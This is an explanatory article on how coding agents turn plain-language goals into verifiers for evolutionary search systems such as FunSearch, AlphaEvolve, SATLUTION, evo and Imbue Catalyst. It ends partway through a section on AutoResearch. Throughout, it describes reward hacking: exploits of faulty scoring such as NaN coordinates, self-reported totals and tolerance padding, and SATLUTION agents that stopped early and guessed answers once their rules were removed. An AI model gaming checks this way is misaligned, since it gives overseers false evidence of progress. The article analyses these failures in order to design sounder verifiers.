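# Turning natural-language optimisation goals into programmatic verifiers with coding agents

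## How search against a scoring program works

Search against a scoring program is a way to improve computer programs, designs and mathematical constructions by trial and selection. One program generates many candidate solutions, and another, the verifier, gives each candidate a pass-or-fail verdict, a score, or both. The method suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as shortening a delivery route or speeding up code.

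Until recently, people wrote verifiers themselves. In 2026, several groups began using coding agents to write them. Coding agents are language models that can read and edit files, run code and act on the results over many steps. A person states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent turns it into a verifier. How much that verifier can be trusted depends a good deal on how the search uses it.

### The loop

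Most of these systems use evolutionary search. They start with one or more candidates, often poor ones. They then repeatedly pick from the stored candidates, usually favouring high scores, alter what they picked to make a new candidate, and run the verifier on it. They store the new candidate if it is good enough and otherwise drop it. The search stops when money or time runs out, or when scores stop improving.

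*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a version of this search that fits in about 400 lines of Python. It keeps one program for solving packing problems as the champion. In each round, a language model receives the champion's source code, a table of scores and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes, then writes a complete new program. The verifier scores the new program on twelve problems, and the program becomes the champion if its total score is higher. The model cost $27.72 for the whole run, which ended with better packings than the published records on ten of the twelve problems. The starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model changed it, and the rewriting raised the total score only from 59.39 to 59.98.

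Bigger systems store many candidates, because a search that improves only one candidate can get stuck on a design that no single change makes better. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents FunSearch, which divides its stored programs into groups and develops each group separately. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each of them from the best program of a surviving group.

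The search picks and stores candidates in much the same way whatever the problem. But the mutation function, which turns an existing candidate into a new one, has to suit the problem, and so does the scoring function, the part of the verifier that returns a number. People used to write both functions.

A good mutation function for programs was very hard to write, because changing one symbol often makes a program crash or compute something else entirely, whereas a small change to one weight in a neural network shifts its behaviour only a little. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a language model helps. It took a correct function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor), and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. The success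 rate of conventional random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and with all five present it failed in every one of 100,000 trials. A small language model trained on the edits that programmers record on GitHub was able to fix all five in a single mutation. The repair needs several changes that fit together, which are common in human edits but almost never occur in random ones.

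The mutation function has since become a full coding agent. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia describe AVO, a system NVIDIA published in March 2026. In a single mutation, AVO's agent can read documentation, compile code, run benchmarks and repair failures before it submits anything. AVO still takes its scoring function as given.

Language models took over mutation first because a bad mutation does little harm. FunSearch drew on the order of a million programs from its model and discarded those that crashed, ran too long or gave invalid output. Nothing in the loop catches a faulty scoring function, so the search keeps the programs that the wrong scores favour and builds on them. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) begins its list of what a person must prepare for such a search with an "unhackable evaluator" (another word for verifier). People also make mistakes in scoring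 functions. The same paper reports several typos in the scoring code supplied with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, for one mathematical problem. After correcting them, Wang and colleagues could no longer compare their results on that problem with AlphaEvolve's.

### How a verifier goes wrong

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a candidate that does not meet the goal, and a false rejection when it fails one that does. An isolated false rejection loses one good candidate, and the next round of the search may well produce another like it. A false acceptance with a high score does more damage because the search generates later candidates from it.

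Often the problem is the choice of measurement, even when the code is correct. A proxy is an easier measurement used in place of the one that matters, and a candidate can improve on the proxy without improving on the real thing. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found this with programming-contest problems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. They ran searches against public scores, then rescored the winning programs on the private tests that the contest organiser uses for judging. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems on which they were rescored, meaning that their gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of run and problem, so the exact percentages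 are not very reliable.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the verifier instead of achieving the goal. It requires no intent to cheat. A mutation can exploit the fault by chance, and the search then keeps it and builds on it because it scores higher.

### A verifier for 26 circles

Researchers have tried many of these systems on the same small geometry problem. The task, as *SeaEvo* (2026) sets it, is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without any overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles may differ in size. Spelled out, the goal comes to four short sentences:

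- Place 26 circles.
- Every circle lies inside a square with sides of length 1.
- No two circles overlap.
- Make the sum of the radii as large as possible.

A candidate program outputs a list of circles, each with a centre (x, y) and a radius r. *Escher-Loop* (2026) gives the conditions as formulas. A circle lies inside the square if r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least r₁ + r₂. In pseudocode the verifier is short:

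```
TOL = 0                                   # numerical tolerance

verify(circles):
    if count(circles) != 26: FAIL         # "Place 26 circles"

    for each circle (x, y, r):
        if x, y or r is not finite: FAIL  # not stated in the goal
        if r <= 0: FAIL                   # not stated in the goal
        if x - r < 0 - TOL: FAIL          # "inside a square"
        if x + r > 1 + TOL: FAIL          # "inside a square"
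        if y - r < 0 - TOL: FAIL          # "inside a square"
        if y + r > 1 + TOL: FAIL          # "inside a square"

    for each pair of circles (a, b):
        if distance(a, b) < r_a + r_b - TOL: FAIL    # "No two overlap"

    return PASS, sum of all r             # "sum of the radii"
```

Each line blocks a way to score well without meeting the goal. Without the check on the number of circles, a candidate could submit a 27th. Packomania, Eckard Specht's table of best known packings, lists a sum of radii of 2.635983 for 26 circles and 2.685979 for 27, so a packing with the extra circle could beat every known packing of 26. The four boundary lines check that the whole circle lies inside the square. A verifier that checked only the centre would accept circles that extend outside the square.

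The overlap line checks all 325 pairs of circles using the distance between their centres. Someone might misread "overlap" as "the outlines cross", but a test for that would accept 26 circles nested around the same centre, all with radii close to one half, for a sum of nearly 13. The distance formula rejects this arrangement.

The goal does not require finite numbers, since no human reader would think of it. But on a computer, operations such as dividing zero by zero produce a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is smaller or larger than something comes out false. A candidate with that value for every coordinate would trigger none of the boundary or overlap failures, even with a radius of 1,000 for each circle. The line on positive radii matters much less, because a negative radius lowers the sum, and any packing leaves gaps where a small circle with a positive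 radius would increase it.

The last line adds up the radii again. In *Escher-Loop*, the candidate program returns its own total along with the circles, and a verifier that used this total would reward a program for reporting a larger number, even if it was wrong. Sander's verifier recomputes the sum and shares no code with the program under test.

The wording of the goal determines every setting except the tolerance. In a good packing the circles touch, and the best one known for 26 circles has 78 contacts, according to Packomania. At each contact the two sides of the test are equal, so a tiny rounding error can make the test fail. With zero tolerance, the verifier may therefore reject a valid packing. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, avoids this by allowing errors of up to 0.000001, while AlphaEvolve itself allows none.

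OpenEvolve's test has a tolerance of a millionth, so adding half a millionth to every radius in a valid packing still passes and raises the sum by 0.000013. Wang and colleagues report 2.63598308 for their own system and 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve, a similar system. The gap between those figures is about a fiftieth of that increase, so ranking them makes sense only if both packings passed the same test. Their lead of 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276 is safer, because taking a full millionth off every radius satisfies the strict test and lowers the sum by only 0.000026. Sander keeps the tolerance at zero and shrinks the circles very slightly to absorb rounding errors. This seems better because it allows no overlaps and barely lowers the score.

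This goal is about as easy to translate into code as any, because every phrase in it has an exact geometric meaning. Even so, people had generally done the translation before the search began. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, includes the formula for each constraint next to the words in the instructions it sends to its language model.

### FunSearch, Eureka and after

FunSearch relied entirely on scoring functions that people had written. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero (counting modulo 3). The user supplied a function that returns the size of the set if it has this property and nothing otherwise. The language model rewrote only a short function that decides which vector to try adding next. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known,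 though only four of 140 runs found one that size. For a second problem, packing items into as few bins as possible, the score was the negative of the number of bins used. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that the method works best when the score measures degrees of improvement, because a pass-or-fail score gives the search little to guide it.

In the same year, a language model also began to write scoring code, for simulated robots. These robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function grades the robot's behaviour as it practises. Reward functions are notoriously awkward to write. In the Eureka system (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a written description of the task, and wrote 16 reward functions at a time. Eureka trained a robot with each one, measured how well the robot did the task, and gave GPT-4 the best reward function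 to improve on. It repeated this process for five rounds.

The benchmark supplied a human-designed task measure, F, which recorded only success or failure for the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks. Eureka searches for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the behaviour that training with R produces. R is a proxy for F, with finer gradations that make it easier to learn from. A robot that learned to exploit a fault in R would tend to score badly on F, and Eureka would then choose a better R. Across 29 tasks, Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83%. This is a strong result, but F was used both to select Eureka's reward functions and to compare them with the experts'.

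In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) point out that Eureka assumes access to the true measure, F. They instead have language models write reward code from an expert's demonstrations. Their search favours code that gives high values to situations from the demonstrations and low values to others. On four simulated walking and hopping robots, training with code written by GPT-4o reached between 77% and 97% of the score from training on the true reward. The method still needs a person or an already competent program to provide the demonstrations.

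The 2026 systems that start from a plain-language goal can require even less from the person, who may supply neither a task measure nor examples of success. A coding agent writes a program from the goal, and that program decides which candidates survive. If the program accepts nested circles, the search has no F that would give them a low score.

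## AlphaEvolve and the conditions that make a goal verifiable

Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have to supply their own verifier. Google Cloud opened the system to all customers in July 2026 and publishes detailed advice on how to write verifiers. A coding agent that writes them has to meet the same requirements as a person.

### What the user writes and what Google runs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. These are Google's own figures. A program could check the answer in each case, and DeepMind limits the system to problems of that kind.

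In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) say that the user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program that solves it (even if badly), and the verifier. Markers in the starting program show which lines AlphaEvolve may rewrite. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the database of candidates, and the component that picks earlier candidates and builds prompts from them.

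The verifier runs on the customer's side. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the customer's machine fetches a new candidate, runs it, and sends back one or more scores, along with short notes on anything that went wrong. The notes help the language models with later attempts. Because Google never runs the verifier, AlphaEvolve treats a wrong score like any other.

DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but getting useful results can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led the search to valid solutions. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends pausing the search and reworking the problem description or the penalties if scores show no clear trend after about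 1,550 candidates.

### One number that rises with real improvement

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* requires the score to rise whenever a candidate really improves. AlphaEvolve always maximises the score, so the verifier returns the negative of any quantity that should fall, such as running time. A program that takes 10 milliseconds scores −10, which is higher than the −12 scored by one that takes 12.

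The same candidate must also get the same score every time. Suppose a run produces 100 equally good candidates, the default number for AlphaEvolve, but the measurement adds a random error to each score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The search would then appear to have made progress, even though the top-scoring candidate is no better than the others.

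When a goal has several parts, Google Cloud suggests starting with a weighted sum, for example

score = w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × running time − w₃ × memory use

after bringing the three quantities to a comparable scale. The weights determine how much accuracy the search may give up for speed. The verifier can also return the scores separately, but Google Cloud recommends at most five. With more, hardly any candidate loses to another on every count, and the search wanders.

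Correctness should not be a term in this sum. Google Cloud recommends a hard gate, which gives a failure score to any candidate that is wrong or breaks a constraint, however fast it is or however few resources it uses. Without a gate, a sorting program that returned its input unchanged would be almost impossible to beat on speed. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes a subtler problem in which fast code is wrong in ways the tests do not catch, so a gate that relies on those tests would let it through.

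Other parts of Google's documentation are hard to reconcile with the hard gate. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, and a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because giving every failing program the same score doesn't show the search which ones are closer to passing. Taken literally, this advice could lead the search to favour broken programs. If correct programs are scored by their negated running time, a broken program with 0.8 beats a correct one with −12.

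The order of checks in Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* largely resolves this. The verifier first checks that the candidate compiles and is safe to run. It then counts how many correctness tests the candidate passes, and measures performance only if the candidate is correct. Partial credit is harmless as long as every incorrect candidate scores below every correct one. For example, a verifier could deduct 10,000 points for each failed test and, when all tests pass, use the negated running time in milliseconds as the score. This works if every correct program finishes in under 10,000 milliseconds.

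### Four ways to measure

Google Cloud distinguishes four ways to produce the score. Many users combine two of them, using one that takes few resources to guide the search and a more resource-intensive one to confirm the best candidates.

| Method | What it suits | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | A quantity that follows from the candidate's output, such as the sum of the radii | Applies a formula |
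| Performance test | The speed or memory use of the candidate program itself | Checks correctness, then runs the program several times on suitable hardware |
| Simulation or another fixed proxy | Something too expensive or too noisy to measure directly | Replays the same recorded or simulated conditions for every candidate |
| Validation on held-out data | The quality of a model that the candidate produces | Trains the model on one part of the data and scores it on another |

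For the 26 circles, direct calculation scores exactly what the user wants, since the packing itself is the result. The other methods score a sample of something larger, so a candidate can score well and still perform badly afterwards. A performance test covers only the inputs somebody chose, a simulation leaves out part of the real world, and future data may differ from the held-out data.

### Goals that people judge by eye

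For some goals, nobody can write a scoring formula, but an expert can tell which of two results is better. Google Cloud recommends conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, for these goals. The user generates pairs of candidate outputs, an expert picks the better one in each pair, and a logistic regression turns those choices into a scoring function.

In the usual form of this method, the user describes each output x by a few measurable features, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. For a chart, these might be the number of colours and the size of the labels. The score is a weighted sum of the features:

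s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The regression looks for the weights that best predict the expert's choices, using this formula for the probability that the expert prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If both outputs have the same score, the predicted probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Once the weights are fixed, a program can score any number of candidates without asking the expert again.

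The fitted function uses only the features somebody thought to include, and it becomes unreliable outside the range of examples the expert saw. Suppose the expert compared reports of 10 to 20 pages and usually preferred the shorter one. Length then gets a negative weight, so an empty report gets the best possible score for length. A search is likely to find such extremes.

Google Cloud advises against using an LLM judge for the live score, because it is "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". An LLM judge is a language model that grades each candidate directly against a rubric (a list of grading criteria), which is less work to set up than a verifier program. But running the judge on every candidate adds delay and expense to the search. The judge may also give the same text a seven one time and an eight the next, which favours lucky candidates. And the search may find wording that raises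 the judge's score without improving the work.

Google Cloud's remedy is to distil the rubric into a fixed function before the search begins. This deals with the delay and the noise but seems a weaker defence against reward hacking, because a function fitted to the judge's grades will reproduce the judge's mistakes. A person can at least read a short list of weights and notice an odd one.

### Computing the measure and capturing the goal

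All this advice concerns whether a program can compute a measure and whether that measure captures what the person asked for. A measure can meet one condition without meeting the other. A program can easily count the words in a report, but word count is a poor measure of its quality. A dieter wants to know whether a diet makes people healthier, but no program can work that out from the recipe.

A program can compute a measure only if it can observe everything the measure depends on. A tool from GitHub Next keeps a coding agent working until it meets a stated goal, and Russell Horton writes in */goooooooal!* that the goal needs "an observable stopping condition". To check "The customers are happy", a program would need some record of what customers think, such as survey answers or cancellations.

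The measurement must also be quick enough to repeat many times. Google Cloud advises keeping each one to about ten minutes and running a quick check first so that only promising candidates get the full measurement. A run can last at most seven days, with up to 30 candidates in progress at once. That allows about 30,000 ten-minute measurements, but only 210 that take a day.

A pass-or-fail check is enough to end the work of an agent like Horton's, which can stop at its first success. An evolutionary search such as FunSearch also needs partial credit for incremental improvements.

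For the measure to capture the goal, people must first agree on what counts as success. Alperen Keles, a blogger, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. If their tests would differ, the tests contain decisions that the goal left open. Even with full agreement, the measure must cover everything that matters, or a candidate can raise its score by doing worse on whatever the measure omits.

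In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei arrives at a similar list but starts from a different observation, that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid quickly. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

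Wei then proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check correlates closely with the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

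Wei calls the fourth property "low noise", but it differs from Google Cloud's requirement that the same candidate always get the same score. A verifier that returns the same wrong score every time meets Google Cloud's requirement but fails Wei's. The score can be wrong even if the verifier computes its measure correctly, because the measure may not capture the goal.

Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so there are few to compare with. Writing a verifier is an example of his more useful point, that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a good set of tests.

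Wei's example of an ideal problem for AlphaEvolve is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Only this one answer matters, so the method that finds it doesn't need to work on other problems. A program that plans deliveries, however, has to work on future orders as well as the ones in the test.

Andrej Karpathy gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*. An AI system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. All three conditions concern whether a program can compute a measure, not whether it is the right measure. Karpathy includes the ability to start again, which Wei does not mention. This matters for anything that happens in the physical world, since a delivery company, for example, cannot repeat a day under the same conditions.

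### "Lower this model's validation loss"

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts data held back from its training, so lower is better. Because a program can compute it and it reflects even small improvements, it is about as good a goal for automatic search as any outside mathematics.

*Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* is a worked example that trains a small Google language model, Gemma 4 E2B, to call software functions. AlphaEvolve can change about a dozen training settings. The verifier trains the model for 200 steps with each candidate's settings and returns the negative of the model's loss on held-out examples. A run of 20 candidates costs between $3.40 and $5.20, and the best candidate in the example reached a loss of 0.7043.

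The goal does not specify how much training each candidate may have. The example fixes the number of steps, but the winning settings doubled the batch size, so the model trained on 3,200 training examples in 200 steps instead of the original 1,600. Some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

The winning candidate also halved the maximum length of an example, from 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 256. The post does not specify whether the verifier also shortens the held-out examples. If it does, the candidate has changed its own test, even though the scoring code lies outside the lines AlphaEvolve may edit. Using the same maximum length for the held-out examples with every candidate would prevent this.

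Lower loss may not be what the person wants, either. The model is meant to call functions correctly, and it can get better on average at predicting the text of a call while still getting one crucial argument wrong. The post's author suggests scoring the accuracy of the calls as a next step.

### "Cut delivery costs without late arrivals"

"Costs" could mean fuel, wages, vehicles or all of them. Companies often use distance as a proxy because it is easy to calculate. Shorter distances usually mean lower costs, but not if the shorter route requires overtime. The logistics company FM Logistic reported a 10.4% improvement in its warehouse routing in a customer statement that Google Cloud published with AlphaEvolve's general release. Google Cloud puts the saving at more than 15,000 km of staff travel.

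"Late" also needs a definition, since it could mean a minute after the promised time or a day after the promised date. No plan can rule out a traffic jam, so "without" can't be taken absolutely. Someone has to decide which traffic conditions the plan must withstand and whether one late parcel in a thousand is acceptable.

The verifier would have to replay past days in a simulation, with the same orders and traffic for every candidate. It would also have to require that the company deliver the parcels, which the goal doesn't mention, because otherwise keeping every van in the depot would reduce the fuel bill to zero with no late deliveries.

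Soft penalties are also dangerous for this goal. If the verifier adds $5 to the cost for each late parcel, a plan that saves $200 by delivering 30 parcels late still scores $50 better. The person asked for savings without late arrivals, so the verifier should reject any plan that exceeds the agreed limit on lateness, however much it saves.

### "Make this report more persuasive"

A program cannot observe persuasion in the text of a report, because persuasion happens in the readers. The goal does not specify who the readers are, and an argument that persuades a finance committee may not persuade engineers. The goal also does not specify the intended result, which might be that readers change their minds, approve a budget or just rate the report as convincing.

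Someone could measure the effect directly by asking people their opinion before and after reading. But reading one version influences how a person responds to the next, so every candidate needs new readers. With 50 readers per candidate, a run of 100 candidates would take 5,000 people, and their answers would be noisy.

A preference model would make the goal computable. An expert would choose the more persuasive report in each of many pairs, and a model fitted to those choices could then score new candidates. But the score would reflect what one expert expects to persuade other people, which is a proxy for what actually persuades them. An LLM judge would have the same problem, along with the others that Google Cloud describes.

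The goal also doesn't require the report to stay accurate, and inventing an impressive statistic may be the easiest way to make the report more persuasive. A hard gate on accuracy could prevent this, but Wei gives fact-checking as an example of a check that can take longer than the writing. Without further proxies, a program can compute neither the persuasiveness score nor the accuracy gate.

### A verifier built by hand

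Even when correctness is defined exactly, a lot of work can remain. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents SATLUTION, a system from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland that uses coding agents to improve SAT solvers. A SAT solver works out whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software. The solvers run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a small mistake can make their answers wrong.

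Yu and colleagues built the verifier by hand before the search started. It first compiles each new solver and runs it on 115 very simple formulas to catch crashes and obvious mistakes, then runs it on harder formulas with known answers. If the solver answers that a formula is satisfiable, it must supply the values, and the verifier substitutes them into the formula. If it answers that no values work, it must supply a proof, which a separate program checks. Requiring this evidence makes answers to a very hard problem much easier to verify.

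Only solvers that pass both stages go on to the speed test, which uses 400 formulas from an annual competition for SAT solvers, held in 2024. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues checked the answers only at the end of this test, and each faulty solver wasted at least an hour and a half. They report that no solver that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

When Yu and colleagues removed the written rules that normally guide the agents, the agents tried shortcuts that the verifier had to catch, such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. In a preliminary trial of 20 rounds without the rules, seven solvers failed and eight more performed significantly worse.

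Performance was harder to define than correctness. For the first 33 rounds, Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's own score, an average running time with a heavy penalty for unsolved formulas, so that the agents would not develop tricks aimed at it. At first the agents worked mainly from the number of formulas solved, and they concentrated on formulas that no values satisfy. After Yu and colleagues added the competition score, the agents shifted towards satisfiable formulas, even though both measures are sensible readings of "make the solver better".

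They then tested the evolved solvers on formulas from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same hardware. This is good evidence that the gains carried over to new formulas. However, the agents struggled when they ran fully automatically, and people stepped in to fix errors and later to suggest broader strategies. The whole project cost less than $20,000.

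Yu and colleagues describe verifier construction as "a key frontier for future coding agents". At the time, they thought it still required human expertise. They expected agents that could build their own verifiers to speed up work on SAT solvers and make similar work possible in other fields, especially chip design, where an undetected error can be very expensive.

Google Cloud now offers its customers a version of this. Under its *Use case implementation guidelines*, they can write the verifier themselves or have a coding agent build it using instruction files from Google. The files work only for Python programs, and Google has tested them on one section of code at a time. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* suggests several requests, one of which is simply to make a model's code faster. Before an agent can write a verifier for that, someone has to decide which inputs and hardware count, and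 whether the model's output may change at all. The guide has the agent walk the user through the set-up, but gives no figures on how often the resulting verifiers are right.

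## Imbue Catalyst: a verifier written from a stated goal

The AI company Imbue released two search tools in 2026, the Darwinian Evolver and Catalyst. The Darwinian Evolver requires users to program the scoring themselves. With Catalyst, users describe in words what they want and how to check it, and coding agents write the verifier.

### The Darwinian Evolver

Imbue open-sourced the Darwinian Evolver in February 2026. It had built the tool to improve Vet, a program that uses language models to check the work of coding agents. Vet combines prompts with the code around them, but existing tools could tune only one prompt at a time. According to Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer*, the evolver suits almost any problem where a language model can understand and edit candidate solutions and their quality can be scored at least roughly.

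The user writes the scoring function and the mutation functions, which ask a language model for changes. Imbue suggests estimating quality from the code itself, for instance by preferring simpler code, in addition to using tests with known answers and direct measurements such as speed. A language model can make this estimate.

The evolver picks parents at random, with better odds for those that score well. It converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 using the same kind of S-shaped curve that conjoint analysis uses for an expert's preferences. The midpoint of the curve is a percentile of the current population's scores, and a second setting controls how strongly the evolver favours high scores. The midpoint rises as the population improves, so differences between good candidates still affect selection late in a run. Candidates with few children get a bonus, which keeps the evolver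 from following one line of descent for the whole run.

The language model receives examples on which the parent failed, but the evolver scores the child on a separate set, so a patch that fixes only those few examples gains little. Before scoring the child in full, the evolver can rerun it on the failed examples and drop it if none has improved. Imbue often found that this made the search more than ten times as efficient in time and cost. The user still has to collect the examples, decide what a correct answer is and turn all of it into code.

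### A description in place of code

Catalyst, which followed in July, removes the need to write scoring and mutation functions by hand. Imbue's *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026) calls a goal verifiable if a program can measure or check how well a candidate achieves it. The user enters the goal, instructions for verifying it and further guidance as ordinary text, and coding agents "translate the specification into an appropriate verifier". In Catalyst's mode for finding scientific explanations, described in Imbue's *Autonomous theory discovery* (2026), language models do most of the scoring.

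Imbue does not explain in either post how the agents make this translation. It does not say whether the user can read the verifier before the search begins, whether anything tests the verifier on good and bad candidates, or whether the verifier stays unchanged while the search compares candidates. It also gives no figures on how often the verifiers are right.

While it works, Catalyst suggests clarifications to the prompt, which the user can accept with a click. This helps only with ambiguities that the agent detects. An agent that interprets "late" as "after the promised day" without checking for other meanings would not suggest clarifying it. Imbue warns that good results depend on a sufficiently specific description.

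### How evo builds a benchmark

A different open-source tool, evo, has a published procedure for the same kind of work. evo-hq, the GitHub project of the developer Alok Kumar Bishoyi, offers it as a plugin for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The user types a command called "discover", if they like with a goal such as "make the JSON parser at src/parser.py faster". (JSON is a common text format for data.) The agent then follows a long file of instructions, a copy of which is available as Tessl's *discover*. In version 0.8.0, the main steps are:

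1. The agent reads the project's documentation, tests and evaluation scripts. It notes which files to improve, whether the score should rise or fall, and which behaviour must never break.
2. It looks for an existing benchmark (a program that runs the code and prints a score). If one obviously measures what the user wants, the agent confirms this choice with the user. Otherwise it proposes several targets and asks the user to pick one.
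3. It registers gates that every later candidate must pass.
4. If there is no suitable benchmark, it builds one in a separate copy of the project. It designs a scoring function, decides how large an improvement has to be to count, and writes 10 to 20 test cases, or 15 to 30 if the answers are fuzzy. For speed, it assembles a realistic workload instead.
5. It writes down specific ways to cheat the benchmark and a countermeasure for each. It also sets aside 30 to 40% of the test cases.
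6. A second agent reviews the benchmark. The first must fix every serious fault before it can continue.
7. It tries everything out on the cheapest possible run, then scores the unmodified code as a baseline.

The user has asked only for a faster JSON parser, so the agent has to decide which files the parser should read in the test and add a gate for correct output. A sensible agent would use the project's existing tests for the gate.

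evo judges a gate only by its exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero means success, so a benchmark that prints a score of 0.0 and ends normally passes as a gate, however bad the candidate is. The instructions have the agent add a minimum score below which the program ends with an error. If the agent built the benchmark itself, it must register a gate that can fail before it starts the baseline run. According to evo-hq, evo automatically adds a gate that requires a minimum score on the held-out test cases.

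This gate is coarse because it uses so few test cases. It has three when 30% of ten are set aside and eight when 40% of 20 are, so a single failure moves the score by between 12 and 33 percentage points. The gate can catch a candidate that has memorised the other cases, but not a misread goal, because the same agent wrote all the cases. If the agent misunderstood what the user meant by "correct", the cases it set aside contain the same mistake.

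Those cases may not be secret either. The instructions tell the agent to assume that the agents running the search can see the right answers, and to rely on detecting cheating. The agent can offer the user a gate that searches each candidate's code for exact answers from the tests, but a candidate that stores the answers in a slightly different form would pass it.

evo's developers have tightened the procedure over time. evo-hq's *Evo discover*, from April 2026, asks for a list of ways to cheat but does not mention leaked answers. Version 0.4.4, in evo-hq's *Discover*, adds the warning about leaks, and the mandatory review came later still. Typical faults that the reviewer must block include training data that overlaps with the test cases, a missing gate, and a benchmark that records a zero when it has actually crashed. These are faults in how the benchmark works. Whether it measures what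 the user meant depends mostly on the second step, where the user picks or confirms the target, and the instructions tell the agent to ask as few questions as possible.

The procedure comes without measurements of how good the resulting benchmarks are. A user can still see which decisions the agent makes and where to look for mistakes, because the benchmark is an ordinary file in the project and the agent must write a summary of what the score means, what each gate protects and how someone might cheat.

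### A population of interpretations

Catalyst uses the finished verifier in an evolutionary search that stores what Imbue calls interpretation strands, whereas most such systems store programs and alter them. A strand is a written account of what one line of agents believes about the problem, based on the experiments it has seen, and a list of open questions and ideas to try. In a search for a better language model, one strand might record the belief that the model is too large to train in the time available, and another that the learning rate drops too early.

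Most rounds only gather data. Catalyst picks several strands, favouring those with high fitness, and a separate agent proposes one experiment for each. Catalyst ranks the proposals by how much they are likely to advance the research and runs the best ones. It then passes the results to the strands it picked and, by default, to three others. An agent updates each strand separately, so the same result can lead to different conclusions in different strands.

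Once the population has grown, Catalyst shows each result to only some of the strands. This makes less use of each experiment, but it keeps a flawed one from misleading the whole population at once.

Every tenth round in Imbue's main test was a scoring round. Agents condense what some of the strands have learned into a short theory. They also split off new strands that interpret the same data differently and often propose bolder experiments. Each of these updated or new strands then gets a fitness score with two parts:

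- An agent writes the best solution it can from the strand's current understanding, and Catalyst evaluates that solution.
- Another agent ranks how novel the strand's research plans are.

A strand's fitness thus uses its solution's score as a proxy for the accuracy of its understanding. Imbue reasons that a more accurate understanding should produce a better solution, which is plausible if the verifier is sound. But if the verifier lets candidates train on the text it later uses to test them, a strand whose theory is that training on that text helps would produce the best-scoring solution. Catalyst would then pick that strand more often to propose new experiments, and the error would spread through the theories as well as the programs.

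A separate review agent checks solutions for signs of reward hacking and departures from the user's instructions. Imbue does not report what this agent caught or what Catalyst does with flagged solutions. In its post on theory discovery, Imbue describes reward hacking and falsified results as unsolved problems and Catalyst's checks for them as "by no means complete". It advises users to verify the results themselves.

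### Five minutes on one GPU

Imbue tested Catalyst on AutoResearch, a task that Andrej Karpathy devised for a single coding agent. The agent receives a script, train.py, that trains a small language model, nanochat, for exactly five minutes on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The agent may change the model's design, the training method and the settings. After each run, it keeps the change if the result improved and undoes it otherwise.

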